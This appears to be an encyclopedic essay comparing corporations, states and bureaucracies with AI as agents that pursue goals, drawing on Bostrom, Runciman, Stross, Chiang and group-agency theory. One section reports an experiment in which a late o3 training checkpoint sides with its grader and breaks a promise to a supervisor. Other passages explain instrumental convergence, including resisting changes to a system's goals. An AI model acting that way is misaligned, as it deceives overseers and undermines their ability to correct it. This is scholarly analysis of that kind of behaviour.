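# Corporations, Bureaucracies and Markets as Precedents for Controlling Artificial Intelligence

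## The argument that past technology was safe because it had no goals

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people would otherwise do by thinking. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued for decades about whether people could lose control of it. The outcome they fear most is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. No such catastrophe has ever happened, so anyone who wants evidence about it has to look at how things that resemble AI in some respect have turned out.

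Precedents for controlling AI can be sought in ordinary technology, such as engines, aircraft and nuclear reactors, or in large organisations. People create companies and government departments, which appear to pursue ends such as profit or security and control far more money and labour than any person does. Some writers conclude that humanity has lived beside powerful artificial agents for centuries, and that their history is the nearest thing to a trial run for AI. How much that history matters depends a good deal on what is wrong, or supposedly wrong, with the evidence from ordinary technology.

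### The argument in premises

To estimate how likely something is in a new case, a forecaster picks a reference class, the set of past cases similar enough to count. An insurer, for example, prices a new driver's policy from the accident record of other drivers of the same age. For AI the tempting reference class is technology in general, where the record is reassuring, since many inventions have killed people and none has finished off humanity. The argument from goals is an attempt to remove AI from that class:

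1. No past technology has destroyed humanity.
2. Past technologies had no goals, and this explains much of their safety.
3. Advanced AI does pursue goals.
4. So the safe record of past technology does not carry over to advanced AI.

This wording of the argument is a reconstruction, but its parts are familiar. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined "superintelligence" as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He warned against predicting its arrival from the history of earlier breakthroughs, partly because such a system could make its own plans. The historian Yuval Noah Harari made the same point in *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), a talk at the World Economic Forum. Harari said that a person decides whether to use a knife to cut salad or commit murder, whereas AI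 is a knife that can decide for itself.

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, explains why goals should matter to safety. When a plane crashes or a reactor melts down, the damage is passive. Radioactive contamination spreads and is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread or to thwart the clean-up. A capable system whose objective people want to frustrate would have reason to work against them. Carlsmith grants that pathogens and computer viruses come closer to this, because they copy themselves, but says that they too lack the relevant agency and intelligence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts the contrast more bluntly, claiming that no other technology actively resists efforts to limit its effects.

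The argument's weak point is its claim that a lack of goals explains why past technology was safe, since other things might explain it. Project Syndicate's *The Boring Truth About AI* (2024) discusses one, the gradual and diffuse way in which inventions from steam engines to antibiotics developed. If slow development kept people safe, AI could be similarly safe as long as it also developed slowly, whether or not it had goals. The speed of AI progress since 2024 has made slow development harder to rely on. Even so, a lack of goals is a plausible explanation of past safety that nobody has shown to be the main one.

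### What a goal adds

An optimizer is any process that reliably pushes the world toward outcomes that score high on some measure, whether or not it has a mind. Natural selection, for example, fills the world with organisms that are good at leaving descendants, without intending anything.

The worry about optimizers that can also plan rests on instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different final goals to seek the same means, such as money, power and survival. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, which Bostrom described in the 2003 paper as a superintelligence whose sole goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It eventually turns the earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories. According to LessWrong's *paperclip maximizer* entry, the example uses paperclips because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because paperclips lack the emotional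 associations of curing cancer or winning wars, so readers focus on the reasoning.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) sets out that reasoning step by step. If a machine built to make paperclips still exists next year, it can make more paperclips then, so it has a reason to survive even if its designers gave it no desire to live. If someone changes its goal, its future self will make fewer paperclips, so it has a reason to prevent the change. Metal, energy and money would let it make more paperclips, so it has a reason to acquire them. None of this requires malice or a desire for power, and the same reasoning applies to a machine whose goal is to count grains of sand.

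The reach of the thesis is disputed. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examines it by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, about whose intrinsic desires we know nothing, and asking what could follow about her choices. Katja Grace (2022) challenges it in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, arguing that "goal-directed" covers a range of systems, from a thermostat to a system that keeps a room at 68 degrees by seizing every worthwhile opportunity, which might include buying research and building a mining empire. In between there may be many systems that reliably bring about some result in familiar surroundings but never look for strange new ways to achieve it. Grace thinks commercial pressure might well favour these, since customers don't want destructive side effects either. The argument from goals therefore depends on AI both having goals and pursuing them persistently enough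 to work around obstacles, including people.

### Whether AI systems pursue anything

An essay from the Oxford Internet Institute defends the view of AI as a tool, arguing that an agent must act with forethought, intention and the capacity to reflect on itself, and that machines currently cannot. In *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), the economist Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit use a less demanding definition, calling something an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing a goal. That description is rarely useful for a rock but often useful for a walking robot, at least until the robot is scrapped. An advantage of this definition is that researchers can test experimentally whether assuming a goal helps predict what a system does when its circumstances change.

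Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, ran an experiment of roughly this kind in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). They studied reinforcement learning, a form of training in which an automated grader scores a model's outputs and training adjusts the model to score higher. This might produce a model that does what its developers intend, or one that does whatever it expects the grader to reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, nobody can tell the two apart by watching how they behave.

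So the researchers pulled them apart. They took saved copies, or checkpoints, from different stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model, a run aimed at capabilities and without safety training. They then trained each checkpoint further on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. In one version of these documents the grader preferred some coding habit, say single quotation marks, while another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. A second copy of the checkpoint got documents with the preferences swapped. The measure is a subtraction:

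gap = R(grader prefers *f*, other party prefers not-*f*) − R(grader prefers not-*f*, other party prefers *f*)

Here *f* is the habit and R is how often the model's code shows it. The gap would be about zero for a model indifferent to both parties and positive for one that follows the grader. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew from early to late checkpoints. The gap between pairs of parties that did not include the grader changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints had simply become more responsive to anyone's preferences.

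They also tried the method on honesty. In this test the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty |
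|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In both conditions, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference to the grader's. Whether the late checkpoint was honest therefore depended largely on what it had learned about the scoring. Unlike an engine or a vaccine, it behaved like something that pursues an outcome and changes its methods when reaching that outcome requires different ones.

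This supports the premise about AI, but the trend comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short pieces of programming. Højmark and colleagues also cannot tell whether a model treats the grader's approval as an end or as a means to something else. They point to related evidence from a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. When Anthropic's researchers intervened against the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour shifted and its training reward fell. None of this shows the persistent, far-reaching pursuit of a goal that would make instrumental convergence dangerous.

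### Whose goals count

Misalignment is a gap between what an agent pursues and what the people it serves or affects want. In a small example, the late o3 checkpoint finished its task by breaking a promise that its developers would have wanted it to keep.

Korinek and Balwit's main contribution is to separate the two groups in the definition, the people an agent serves and the people it affects. Direct alignment means that the agent serves its owner or operator. They illustrate its failure with Ted, who builds a program to screen résumés and leaves out applicants' race to avoid racial bias. The program's choices are still biased because it picks up names, addresses and schools that correlate with race. Social alignment means that the agent also respects everyone else it affects. They illustrate its failure with Mark, whose recommendation system keeps people on a social network but increases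 political polarization. Mark learns about this and keeps using the system. It does what he wants, but the public bears an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction and so is missing from its price.

Korinek and Balwit then change one detail and suppose that the polarization dismays Mark. The software and its effects are the same as before, but now direct alignment has failed as well, because he gave the system too narrow a goal. Whether direct alignment has failed therefore depends on what the operator wants, and one cannot determine it by examining the machine alone. Social alignment requires a system to weigh harms and benefits as society would, which can still leave some people worse off. Because people disagree about how to weigh them, Korinek and Balwit ask only that the system not contradict the rankings on which people generally agree.

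This kind of problem is much older than computers. Economists call one version the principal–agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to serve your interests when you cannot fully observe what they do. For instance, a homeowner who cannot see behind the plaster has to take the electrician's word for the wiring. Economists usually take the electrician's aims as given and look for incentives for honest work, while AI developers try to build aims into their systems. Korinek and Balwit think people overstate this difference, since parents and military leaders also try to shape what others want. A post on the blog The Roots of Progress treats an AI takeover as an extreme principal–agent problem in which the agent is far more powerful than the principal.

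### The counterexample and what it would have to show

If that view is right, corporations, bureaucracies, states and markets are obvious precedents to examine. People made them, they seem to pursue goals, they are far stronger than any individual, and humanity has survived them. Korinek and Balwit define agency loosely enough to include businesses and governments. The political theorist David Runciman and the science-fiction writers Charles Stross and Ted Chiang have each compared such institutions with AI, and Grace uses corporations to make a parallel argument.

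The counterexample is to the claim that the powerful things people made in the past had no goals. That claim is false if ways of organising people count as technology. A defender of the argument can reply that "technology" meant machines, but must then explain why we can learn nothing about software with goals from organisations with goals.

There are answers to that. Carlsmith classes nations and corporations as human agents, since people are their central parts, and adds that this need not make them innocuous. Bostrom denies that a corporation is a superintelligence, because it is too loosely integrated to count as a single intellect. Harari, in *An AI scenario you should not ignore*, observes that American law already treats corporations as persons, but that until now human beings have had to make all their decisions. Each of these replies leaves room for organisations to have goals, and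 disputes how much they resemble AI in other ways. To count as a precedent, then, a case has to meet several conditions at once:

1. People made it.
2. It has goals of its own.
3. Those goals diverge from the interests of people it affects.
4. It is more powerful than they are.
5. What restrained it could also restrain AI.

A company can overpower any one of its customers and still be weaker than all of them acting together through a legislature. The condition about power concerns the second comparison, because that is the one that matters for humanity's survival. The condition about restraint is the hardest to meet. A case could meet all the others and show only that people once got through a similar problem by means that would be useless against software.

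A thermostat is a poor fit for this list. People made it, and it steers toward an outcome by turning up the heating when someone opens a window. But the householder chose the temperature, so the goal is hardly the thermostat's own. Carlsmith excludes thermostats from his class of planning agents because they do not use a model of the world to plan. The chosen temperature may not suit whoever feels the cold most, which is a divergence of interests of a sort, but that person can still turn the dial.

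Unlike a thermostat, a steam engine is powerful, at least in the crude sense that it can outpull many horses and its boiler can burst and kill everyone nearby. But it has no goal. The nearest thing to one is the governor that James Watt fitted to his engines, a pair of spinning weights that holds the speed steady as a thermostat does temperature. Safety valves and boiler inspections made steam engines safer, but they worked on a machine that did nothing to defeat them.

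## What Runciman, Stross and Chiang say about corporations, states and AI

### The state as an automaton

People compared institutions to machines long before there were computers. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes did so at the start of *Leviathan* (1651), his book about the state. He begins with automata, engines such as watches that move themselves by springs and wheels. If life is only motion that begins from some part inside a body, he reasons, then a watch has an artificial life and a heart is a kind of spring. He adds that human skill can imitate man as well as the animals, and that the result is the commonwealth or state, an artificial man bigger and stronger than the natural men it exists to protect.

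David Runciman's *The Handover* (2023), a book about states, corporations and AI, starts from this passage. Runciman points out that Hobbes was writing amid the English Civil War, just after the Thirty Years War, and had a low opinion of people in groups because crowds rioted and parliaments encouraged posturing. Hobbes preferred a monarchy, although royal intermarriage could easily produce a dim-witted king. He wanted the state to be a mechanism that would keep working whoever was in charge.

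Runciman calls the state an artificial agent, something people built that acts in the world on a scale no person could manage. He does not call it intelligent, because Hobbes never credits the state with an intelligence of its own, any more than Hobbes thinks a watch can think. Many people acting together are stronger than one, but they are no smarter. Runciman therefore thinks the historian of science George Dyson goes too far in *Darwin Among the Machines* (1997), which comes close to reading Hobbes as a prophet of AI and treats Leviathan as a diffuse artificial organism, rather like a computer network. Runciman's state is a much clearer precedent for living with things that are stronger than people than for living with things that are cleverer.

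### Machines that work whoever is in them

Runciman thinks modern states and corporations have more in common with smart machines than with the powerful organisations that existed long before Hobbes, mainly because the modern ones can be replicated. The Catholic Church has lasted two thousand years, and the Roman Empire lasted longer than any state that exists today, but it used to be very hard to move a way of organising people from one place to another. Now there seems to be a blueprint. He observes that Denmark and South Korea are both prosperous, so they must have something in common, though they share few other attributes. He concedes that because copying looks easy, many people have underestimated how hard it is.

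Runciman calls the spread of modern states and corporations the First Singularity. Futurists use "the Singularity" for a coming moment when advances in machines change what it is to be human, and Runciman argues that such a change has already happened once. Economic growth had been close to stagnant for millennia, then rose sharply over the past two centuries. Life expectancy more than doubled, and education and leisure stopped being privileges of an elite. Runciman lists other names for the same transformation, among them the scientific revolution, the Industrial Revolution and luck, and claims only that modern states and corporations facilitated it. The First Singularity is therefore rather weak evidence about artificial agents, since an unknown share of the improvement may be due to steam engines and vaccines.

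Runciman doesn't treat humanity's experience with states and corporations as reassuring. He writes in the introduction that they "have the power to kill us all", and that nobody can say they never will merely because they haven't yet. In his view, if war or the exhaustion of natural resources ends the world, states and corporations will have ended it. He went further in a 2023 conversation with the journalist Helen Lewis, published as the *Lewis-Runciman transcript*. He argued that states and corporations control all the main worries of people who study existential risk: killer robots, climate change, biological attacks or accidents, and nuclear war. A catastrophe caused by robots would therefore really be a loss of control over the political and economic machinery behind them.

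Slashdot's *Maybe We Already Have Runaway Machines*, which excerpts a report on Runciman's book, says he compares the state to a general AI, because it serves many functions, and the corporation to a narrow AI, because it serves particular purposes that the state leaves alone. In his account, governments fail by becoming exploitative and corrupt, and corporations fail by becoming so independent that the people making the money also make the rules. Citizens do best when state and corporate power balance each other, in what the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson call a "narrow corridor". In the conversation with Lewis, Runciman says that even the most powerful companies have neither an army nor a currency. He cites Libra, a currency that Mark Zuckerberg planned to launch and the US Treasury promptly stopped.

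If this is right, restraining a powerful artificial agent takes another at least as powerful, and the prospects for AI depend on whether states can restrain it. Runciman told a member of Lewis's audience that AI will be a force for good or ill depending on how people design the institutions that control it. The critic Blake Smith draws a gloomier conclusion in his review *Cyborgs Old & New*. He argues that states and corporations are the best available means of restraining AI, but that both already use it in ways that undermine freedom and neither looks likely to contain it. Runciman also worries that AI could let institutions do without the people they have always needed.

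### Revenue as a shared goal

Runciman had been making the comparison for some years before the book. He gave a talk called *States, corporations, thinking machines* (2017) at a symposium on kinds of intelligence. In December of that year the science-fiction writers Stross and Chiang each published a version of the comparison. Both wrote about companies and said much less about states.

Charles Stross (2017), in *Dude, you broke the future!*, a speech to a computer-security congress in Leipzig, said that AI arrived between 1553 and 1844, counting "the very old, very slow AIs we call corporations". He gave no reason for the first date. The second is the year of the British Joint Stock Companies Act, which created a register where any legal person could pay a fee to enter a company as a separate legal person. Stross took his definition of a corporation from Stewart Kyd, who wrote the first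 English treatise on corporate law in the 1790s. Kyd described a corporation as many individuals united into one body, with perpetual succession and the capacity to own property, make contracts and sue as an individual can.

Stross builds on this by comparing companies to living things. A company can replace employees who stop doing their jobs, much as a body replaces its cells. Even chief executives are dispensable, and Stross's example is the film producer Harvey Weinstein, who had lost his position a couple of months earlier. Companies also die, despite Kyd's perpetual succession. By Stross's figures, the typical lifespan of a firm in the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell from 60 years in the 1950s to under 20.

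The speech is mainly about companies' goals. Elon Musk had been warning about the paperclip maximizer, and Stross replies that Musk already owns several machines of that kind, since Tesla maximizes batteries and SpaceX maximizes payload in orbit. Whatever else they pursue, all companies need to make money, because one that doesn't goes bankrupt or is taken over by a bigger one. Stross calls this a case of instrumental convergence, and adds that the easiest way to keep making money is sometimes to influence the law, through lobbyists or bribes, instead of working on the product.

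Stross makes a good case that companies converge on seeking money and a weaker one that they are maximizers. He says that making money is as vital to companies as breathing is to mammals, but mammals don't try to breathe as much as possible. A company's need for revenue explains why it seeks enough, not why it would seek all it can get. Competition might explain that, if firms content with enough lose out to firms that seek more. Stross hints at this when he talks about predators but doesn't develop the argument. A paperclip maximizer also has only one goal, while Stross says near the end of the same passage that existing companies have several agendas at once, including expansion and the desires of whoever currently runs them.

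Stross's main example is the car. He admits that the car industry alone is not a pure maximizer, but taken together with oil, road-building and accident insurance, it looks to him like a system that kills about 1.25 million people a year in accidents as a side effect of selling vehicles. He also uses the car industry to show that restraint can work. In the 1930s brakes on all four wheels were optional, in the 1950s seat belts were not standard, and in the 1970s cars had no crumple zones. He credits the law with changing this, and calls regulatory agencies the usual tool for stopping such systems from getting out of control. These agencies are unreliable because industries capture them and rules lag behind technology.

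He concludes that if the law copes badly with slow AIs that use bribery, it will cope worse with fast software AIs that change before a court can rule. In his analogy, corporations were easier to control because they were slow.

Stross dismissed transhumanism, the movement that looks forward to the Singularity, as a warmed-over Christian heresy, and saw little evidence that "human-like, self-directed" AI was coming any time soon. That forecast has held up poorly, since training has produced models that adjust their behavior to obtain a particular outcome, such as the late o3 checkpoint in the experiment by Højmark and colleagues. His argument about regulation still holds, and is if anything more pressing when the fast systems also pursue particular outcomes.

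### Whether the fear is a projection

Ted Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, also starts from Musk, who had described an AI given the task of picking strawberries. As it improves itself, it decides that the way to pick the most strawberries is to destroy civilization and cover the earth with strawberry fields. Chiang asks why technologists take this seriously. He says the notion of superintelligence is so vague that one could as easily imagine a benevolent genie, or a mathematician that spends all its time on theorems nobody else can follow. Yet Silicon Valley imagines something that grows exponentially, destroys its competitors and accepts no outside control. Chiang argues that technology start-ups behave this way, or would like to, and that their leaders are picturing capitalism when they try to imagine AI.

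Chiang's argument depends on what he calls insight. In psychology the word means recognising one's own condition, as when a person with a mental illness knows that they are ill. The strawberry picker can outwit humanity, but it never steps back to ask whether its plan is a good idea, as almost every adult has done at some point. Chiang found this implausible until he noticed that corporations behave the same way. The people who run them are presumably capable of insight, but the market doesn't reward them for using it. One of his examples is Uber, which wanted more drivers with new cars, so it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments directly from their earnings.

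Chiang's own example weakens his argument. A company run by people with insight can still behave as if it had none, so understanding that a plan is bad does not automatically lead to dropping it. A superintelligence might likewise know that nobody wants a planet of strawberries and plant them anyway. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander makes this point in a January 2018 reply, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. Facebook can be said to know that people value offline friendships, because its employees do, but it has no incentive to act on that knowledge.

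Alexander accepts much of the comparison. Evolution optimizes for reproduction, capitalism for money and politics for getting elected, and he puts corporations and future superintelligences together in a category of "non-human optimizers". But he denies that this resemblance makes the fear of AI baseless. He says that fusion power plants would resemble stars, and that nobody concludes from this that such plants will never exist.

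Alexander also disputes the diagnosis of projection, drawing partly on his own practice. A patient says that her husband hates their children, and an amateur therapist decides that she unconsciously hates them herself, but the husband turns out to be abusing them. To show how easy such resemblances are to find, Alexander offers a mock explanation of black holes, in which superstar physicists invented them because they themselves suck up resources that ought to go to the humanities. Finally, he argues that the psychology of technology billionaires cannot explain where the worry about AI came from, because it began with Bostrom at Oxford and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject, and only later spread to Silicon Valley.

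These objections seriously weaken the argument from projection, but they don't show that AI is dangerous. A few of Alexander's readers complained that he had given no direct reason to think it is. He answered that he would reply to a direct argument when Chiang made one, and pointed to a set of answers he had already written on superintelligence.

Other readers thought Alexander had missed the point. One said Chiang was arguing that capitalism is dangerous for the kinds of reasons that billionaires think AI is dangerous, which implies nothing about whether AI is safe. Chiang's later remarks partly support this reading. In a 2021 interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, which *Ted Chiang: Fears of Technology Are Fears of Capitalism* quotes, he said that most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism. But he also dismisses the danger from AI itself. In the 2017 essay he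 denies that the doomsayers' sincerity means there is a real threat. In an interview for Billy Perrigo's profile *Ted Chiang* in *Time*, he called a computer that makes itself superintelligent an interesting idea for a story and said it was jarring to hear people discuss it as something that will happen. So Alexander was right about what Chiang believes, though the essay's criticism of companies doesn't depend on that belief.

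Alexander's fusion example also proves a little more than he needs. A star is rather good evidence that fusion releases energy, because a fusion plant would work by the same physical process. When two things share a mechanism, the record of one is evidence about the other. In this case, a shared mechanism would support both Chiang's fear of companies and Musk's fear of AI.

There may even be a causal link. The historian Jill Lepore, who wrote *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, told Scientific American that, in Chiang's view, robots have no particular reason to behave this way except that the people programming them run corporations that do. Put like that, the debunking argument becomes a reason to expect that AI built for companies' purposes will resemble ruthless companies.

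The political scientist Henry Farrell bases the comparison on how AI and institutions represent society, rather than on the pursuit of a goal. In Tim Sahay's *Seven Kings (with Henry Farrell)* (2026), he treats AI as a "social technology" like markets and bureaucracies. Each produces a simplified representation of a complex society, as a compressed image file keeps the outline of a photograph and loses detail. A representation can mislead people who rely on it even if it has no goal, so Farrell's comparison doesn't support an argument about what happens when artificial agents pursue goals.

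### Three conclusions from one comparison

The most cheerful conclusion is that AI is manageable because corporations have been. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* describes corporations as sociopaths with legal rights that have done great damage but have also been a force for good and mostly obeyed the law. Corporate boards already delegate power, and the essay predicts that they will delegate more and more of it to computers until machines run the world. It expects this to go well because the first superhuman machines will be expensive and use enormous amounts of electricity, so they will have to earn money by providing things that people want. The predicted result is a world much like the present one, but with cheaper goods and more leisure.

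The Edge essay and Stross both say that an artificial agent must earn money to survive, but they draw opposite conclusions. They disagree about whether serving customers is the easiest way to get paid. For ordinary companies, laws and competition often make it so. A machine that was far better than any person at lobbying or fraud would have easier ways, and one whose running costs had fallen, or whose owner was willing to support it, would not need customers at all. The Edge essay itself says only that intelligent machines will be motivated to cater to humans "at least for a while".

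It also predicts that governments will run the first superintelligent machines. It argues that this is much more hazardous because governments write their own laws and compete through taxation, subterfuge and war. Its optimism about corporations therefore depends on someone else making the rules. An AI that nobody could hold to the rules would resemble the essay's governments more than its corporations.

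Stross concludes that AI is dangerous because the restraints that partly worked on companies will be too slow for software. This assumes that regulators will remain slower than the technology, which the history of companies cannot establish by itself. Regulators have been slow compared with the web, but they might become faster, for instance by using AI themselves. Stross's conclusion is also narrower than the fear of extinction, since his examples are road deaths, bribery and damage to democracy, which are serious harms that humanity can survive.

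Chiang thinks the real danger is corporations, and that AI matters because it makes them stronger. In an interview with the novelist Charlie Jane Anders, *A.I. Stories in the Age of AI Hype* (2026), he recalled asking in his 2023 essay "Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?" whether AI could do anything other than "sharpen the knife blade of capitalism". He told Anders that it is very easy to see how AI helps capital against labour, but very hard to see how it helps labour against capital. This version of his argument leaves out the psychology of Silicon Valley, which makes it much harder to answer with jokes.

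Chiang gave his fullest defence of this position to Julien Crockett in *Life Is More Than an Engineering Problem* (2025). He said that large corporations behave much worse than most of the people who work for them, and he did not think that solving a math problem could fix this. He asked whether anyone would want ExxonMobil to have an AI that is better than people at its tasks and does exactly what its owner tells it to. He could not see any corporation buying the alternative, an AI that does what is best for the world even when its owner asks for something else. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, the market would supply direct alignment but not social alignment. This is a strong objection to treating the control of AI as a purely technical problem, though the law could still require what no customer would pay for.

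The conclusions about AI and about corporations are compatible, and one of Alexander's readers sensibly proposed worrying about both. Chiang can treat corporations as the whole danger only by assuming that AI will remain an obedient instrument. He makes that assumption when he tells Crockett that AI systems lack preferences and will continue to lack them for the foreseeable future. He may mean felt preferences, like a pet's, and no experiment on behaviour can refute that claim. But an AI can be a bad instrument without feeling anything. For example, the late o3 checkpoint tended to side with its grader over OpenAI's leadership.

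## Whether corporations and bureaucracies have goals of their own

Stross and Chiang write about companies as though companies had goals. If that is only a figure of speech, the history of corporations is a history of what people did with a legal form, and is poor evidence about machines that pursue goals.

### A board that can decide what most of its members oppose

A group agent is an organisation whose decisions are best explained by its own beliefs and aims, and not only by those of its members. The best-known defence of this idea is *Group Agency* (2011), by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. They rely on a voting problem that Pettit calls the discursive dilemma in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003).

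Suppose a three-member board has agreed to build a chemical plant only if the plant would be both safe and profitable. The members think as follows:

| | Safe? | Profitable? | Build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The board's majority votes are inconsistent even though each member's views are consistent. A majority thinks the plant is safe, a majority thinks it is profitable, and a majority votes against building it. If the board follows its votes on the reasons, it builds a plant that two of its three members oppose. If it votes only on the plant, it rejects one that meets its own published test. It could also overrule one of the majorities on the reasons, for example by declaring the plant unsafe although most members think it is safe.

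In one of Pettit's examples, three workers who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They will do it if the danger is serious, the equipment works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these conditions, so all three oppose the sacrifice. Yet each condition passes by two votes to one, so if the group bases its decision on those votes, it will make a sacrifice that none of its members supports.

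List and Pettit proved that changing the voting rule doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a rule must work for any combination of individually consistent opinions, count all members equally, and settle every question in the same way, using only the votes on that question. Any such rule will sometimes give the group inconsistent or incomplete judgments.

Pettit argues that a group can still end up with inconsistent decisions if it votes only on what to do and never on why. A political party might vote in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September a majority may well favour more spending on everything else, even if each member's preferred budget balances. A party that followed all three majorities would be ridiculed, so it has to let its earlier decisions limit its later ones, sometimes against the wishes of the current majority. On Pettit's account, a group that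 does this regularly is an agent in its own right, because it keeps its judgments consistent over time even when that means departing from its members' views.

### "The company wants" as shorthand

The philosopher Anthony Quinton, whom Pettit argues against, held that talk of a group's attitudes is an indirect way of talking about its members. To say that the working class is determined to resist a law means that all or most workers are. The case of the pay rise refutes this version of the view, since the group reaches a judgment that no member holds. A more careful individualist can reply that the workers share a willingness to go along with whatever the procedure produces. On this account, "the company has decided" is shorthand for a fact about people and the rules they have accepted.

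Members can also manipulate the procedure. If B knows that the board will vote on the reasons, B can vote "unsafe" while believing the plant to be safe. The board then votes two to one that the plant is unsafe, which blocks it. Anyone who treated the board as a single mind would think it had changed its opinion about safety, even though no member had changed theirs.

There are also empirical doubts. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports a first test of whether the dilemma commits social scientists to the view that groups have minds, and finds no break between the attitudes of groups and those of their members. It takes the dilemma as a lesson about institutional design, because people expect more consistency from a person than from a majority vote. In *Accounting for groups*, Alexander and Morley (2021) object that the axioms behind List and Pettit's argument do not naturally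 describe how groups reach judgments.

List has another argument, which does not depend on voting. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) argues that social scientists cannot make sense of what firms and states do without treating them as agents, and that if an explanation requires some property, we have a provisional reason to believe the property is real. Physicists believe in electromagnetic fields for the same reason. List's examples include the economic theory of the firm, and he remarks that a profit-maximizing company may fit economists' picture of a rational, self-interested agent better than any human does.

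The profit-maximizing firm is a weaker example than it seems. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) argues that what economists called the theory of the firm was really a theory of markets. That theory treated the firm as a black box that maximizes profit, and said little about how people with conflicting aims inside the firm produce that result. Economists may therefore need to assume that firms maximize profit when they predict prices, but not when they explain a particular company.

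### Replacing the whole staff

Suppose a company sells only to hospitals, and still does after every director, manager and clerk has been replaced over twenty years. Nobody who chose the policy remains, so "the company wants to sell to hospitals" cannot be shorthand for what those people want. Pettit's theory predicts that the policy will last, because earlier commitments bind later members. The individualist can answer that the new staff learned the policy when they arrived and follow it because they want to keep their jobs, and that the policy would end if they all stopped following it.

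So both accounts can explain why the policy lasts, but lasting is weak evidence of a goal, because patterns can last without one. Wheat prices, for example, can dip at every harvest long after the original traders have retired. A better test is how the company responds to an obstacle. If hospitals stop buying, new staff who are only following a habit will keep visiting them until the money runs out. If the staff instead redesign the product or lobby whoever funds the hospitals, then the company's budgets, bonuses and job descriptions are steering new people toward the old outcome by a new route. An organisation that passes this test is a goal-pursuing artifact, meaning something people made that steers events toward an outcome and adjusts its actions when obstructed. This is true whether or not it has a mind beyond those of its members.

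For anyone trying to control a company, knowing what drives its decisions matters more than knowing whether it really has goals of its own. Changing the bonuses or the voting procedure may achieve a good deal, while persuading one employee that a plan is bad will often achieve little, because someone else can do the job.

List's comparison with AI likewise doesn't depend on what an agent is made of. He counts something as an intentional agent if it has states that represent how things are, states that set goals, and the capacity to act on its goals in light of what it believes. For Korinek and Balwit, it is enough that describing something in terms of goals is useful, but List treats that usefulness only as good evidence that the thing meets his conditions. Since these conditions don't require a brain, he suggests that group agents are a special case of AI whose hardware is social instead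 of electronic.

The comparison between companies and AI systems is weaker in one respect, which List discusses mainly in a footnote. A company is made up of people, so it can act only when some of them act. People design an AI system and switch it on, but they are not part of it, and it may then run with little or no human input. An organisation can therefore have a goal that none of its members shares and still need their cooperation at every step.

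### What a corporation pursues

Corporations are usually said to have the goal of making a profit, and the source usually cited is Milton Friedman's *A Friedman doctrine* (1970). Friedman argued that an executive is an employee of the owners and should run the business as they wish, which generally means making as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. He thought an executive who cuts pollution by more than the law requires or the company's interest justifies is in effect taxing the shareholders and deciding how to spend the proceeds.

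Friedman's essay argues for what executives ought to do, though people often cite it as a description of what corporations do. He wrote it because so many businessmen were saying something else. He also didn't attribute goals to the corporation itself. "Only people can have responsibilities," he wrote, and if the founders set up a hospital, its manager's task is to provide care. But he gave reasons to expect a pull toward profit. Shareholders may dismiss an executive who spends their money on good causes, and customers may leave for a cheaper rival.

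A corporation that followed Friedman's advice would have direct alignment with its owners. Its social alignment would go only as far as law and custom required, and everything else would be the government's job. This division of labour is reasonable as long as the government writes the rules, but much worse when companies help write them.

Herbert Simon, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978, doubted that managers could maximize profit even if they tried, because they know only some of their options and have limited time to compare them. *Herbert Simon’s theories of organizations* (2019) counts his alternative, "satisficing", among his paradigm-changing contributions to the theory of rational behaviour. A manager who satisfices decides what would be good enough, say a return of 10 percent, and searches only until an option reaches it. If none does, the manager lowers the target.

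In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March questioned whether a firm has a single goal. They held that only individuals have goals, and they described the firm as a coalition. The sales department wants full warehouses so it never has to turn away an order, while the finance department wants them nearly empty because unsold stock ties up money. The departments bargain, and the firm attends to their demands at different times, so it may never have to reconcile them.

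Many economists were unimpressed by this kind of research. Simon's Nobel lecture quotes Edward Mason, who commented on an early survey of it in 1952 and doubted that the new concept of the firm was much better for economic analysis than the old idea of an entrepreneur. Mason was probably right for some purposes. An imaginary entrepreneur who maximizes profit is good enough for predicting how more expensive flour will affect the price of bread. It is less helpful for predicting what a particular bakery will do when an inspector closes one of its ovens, and most questions about control are of this second kind.

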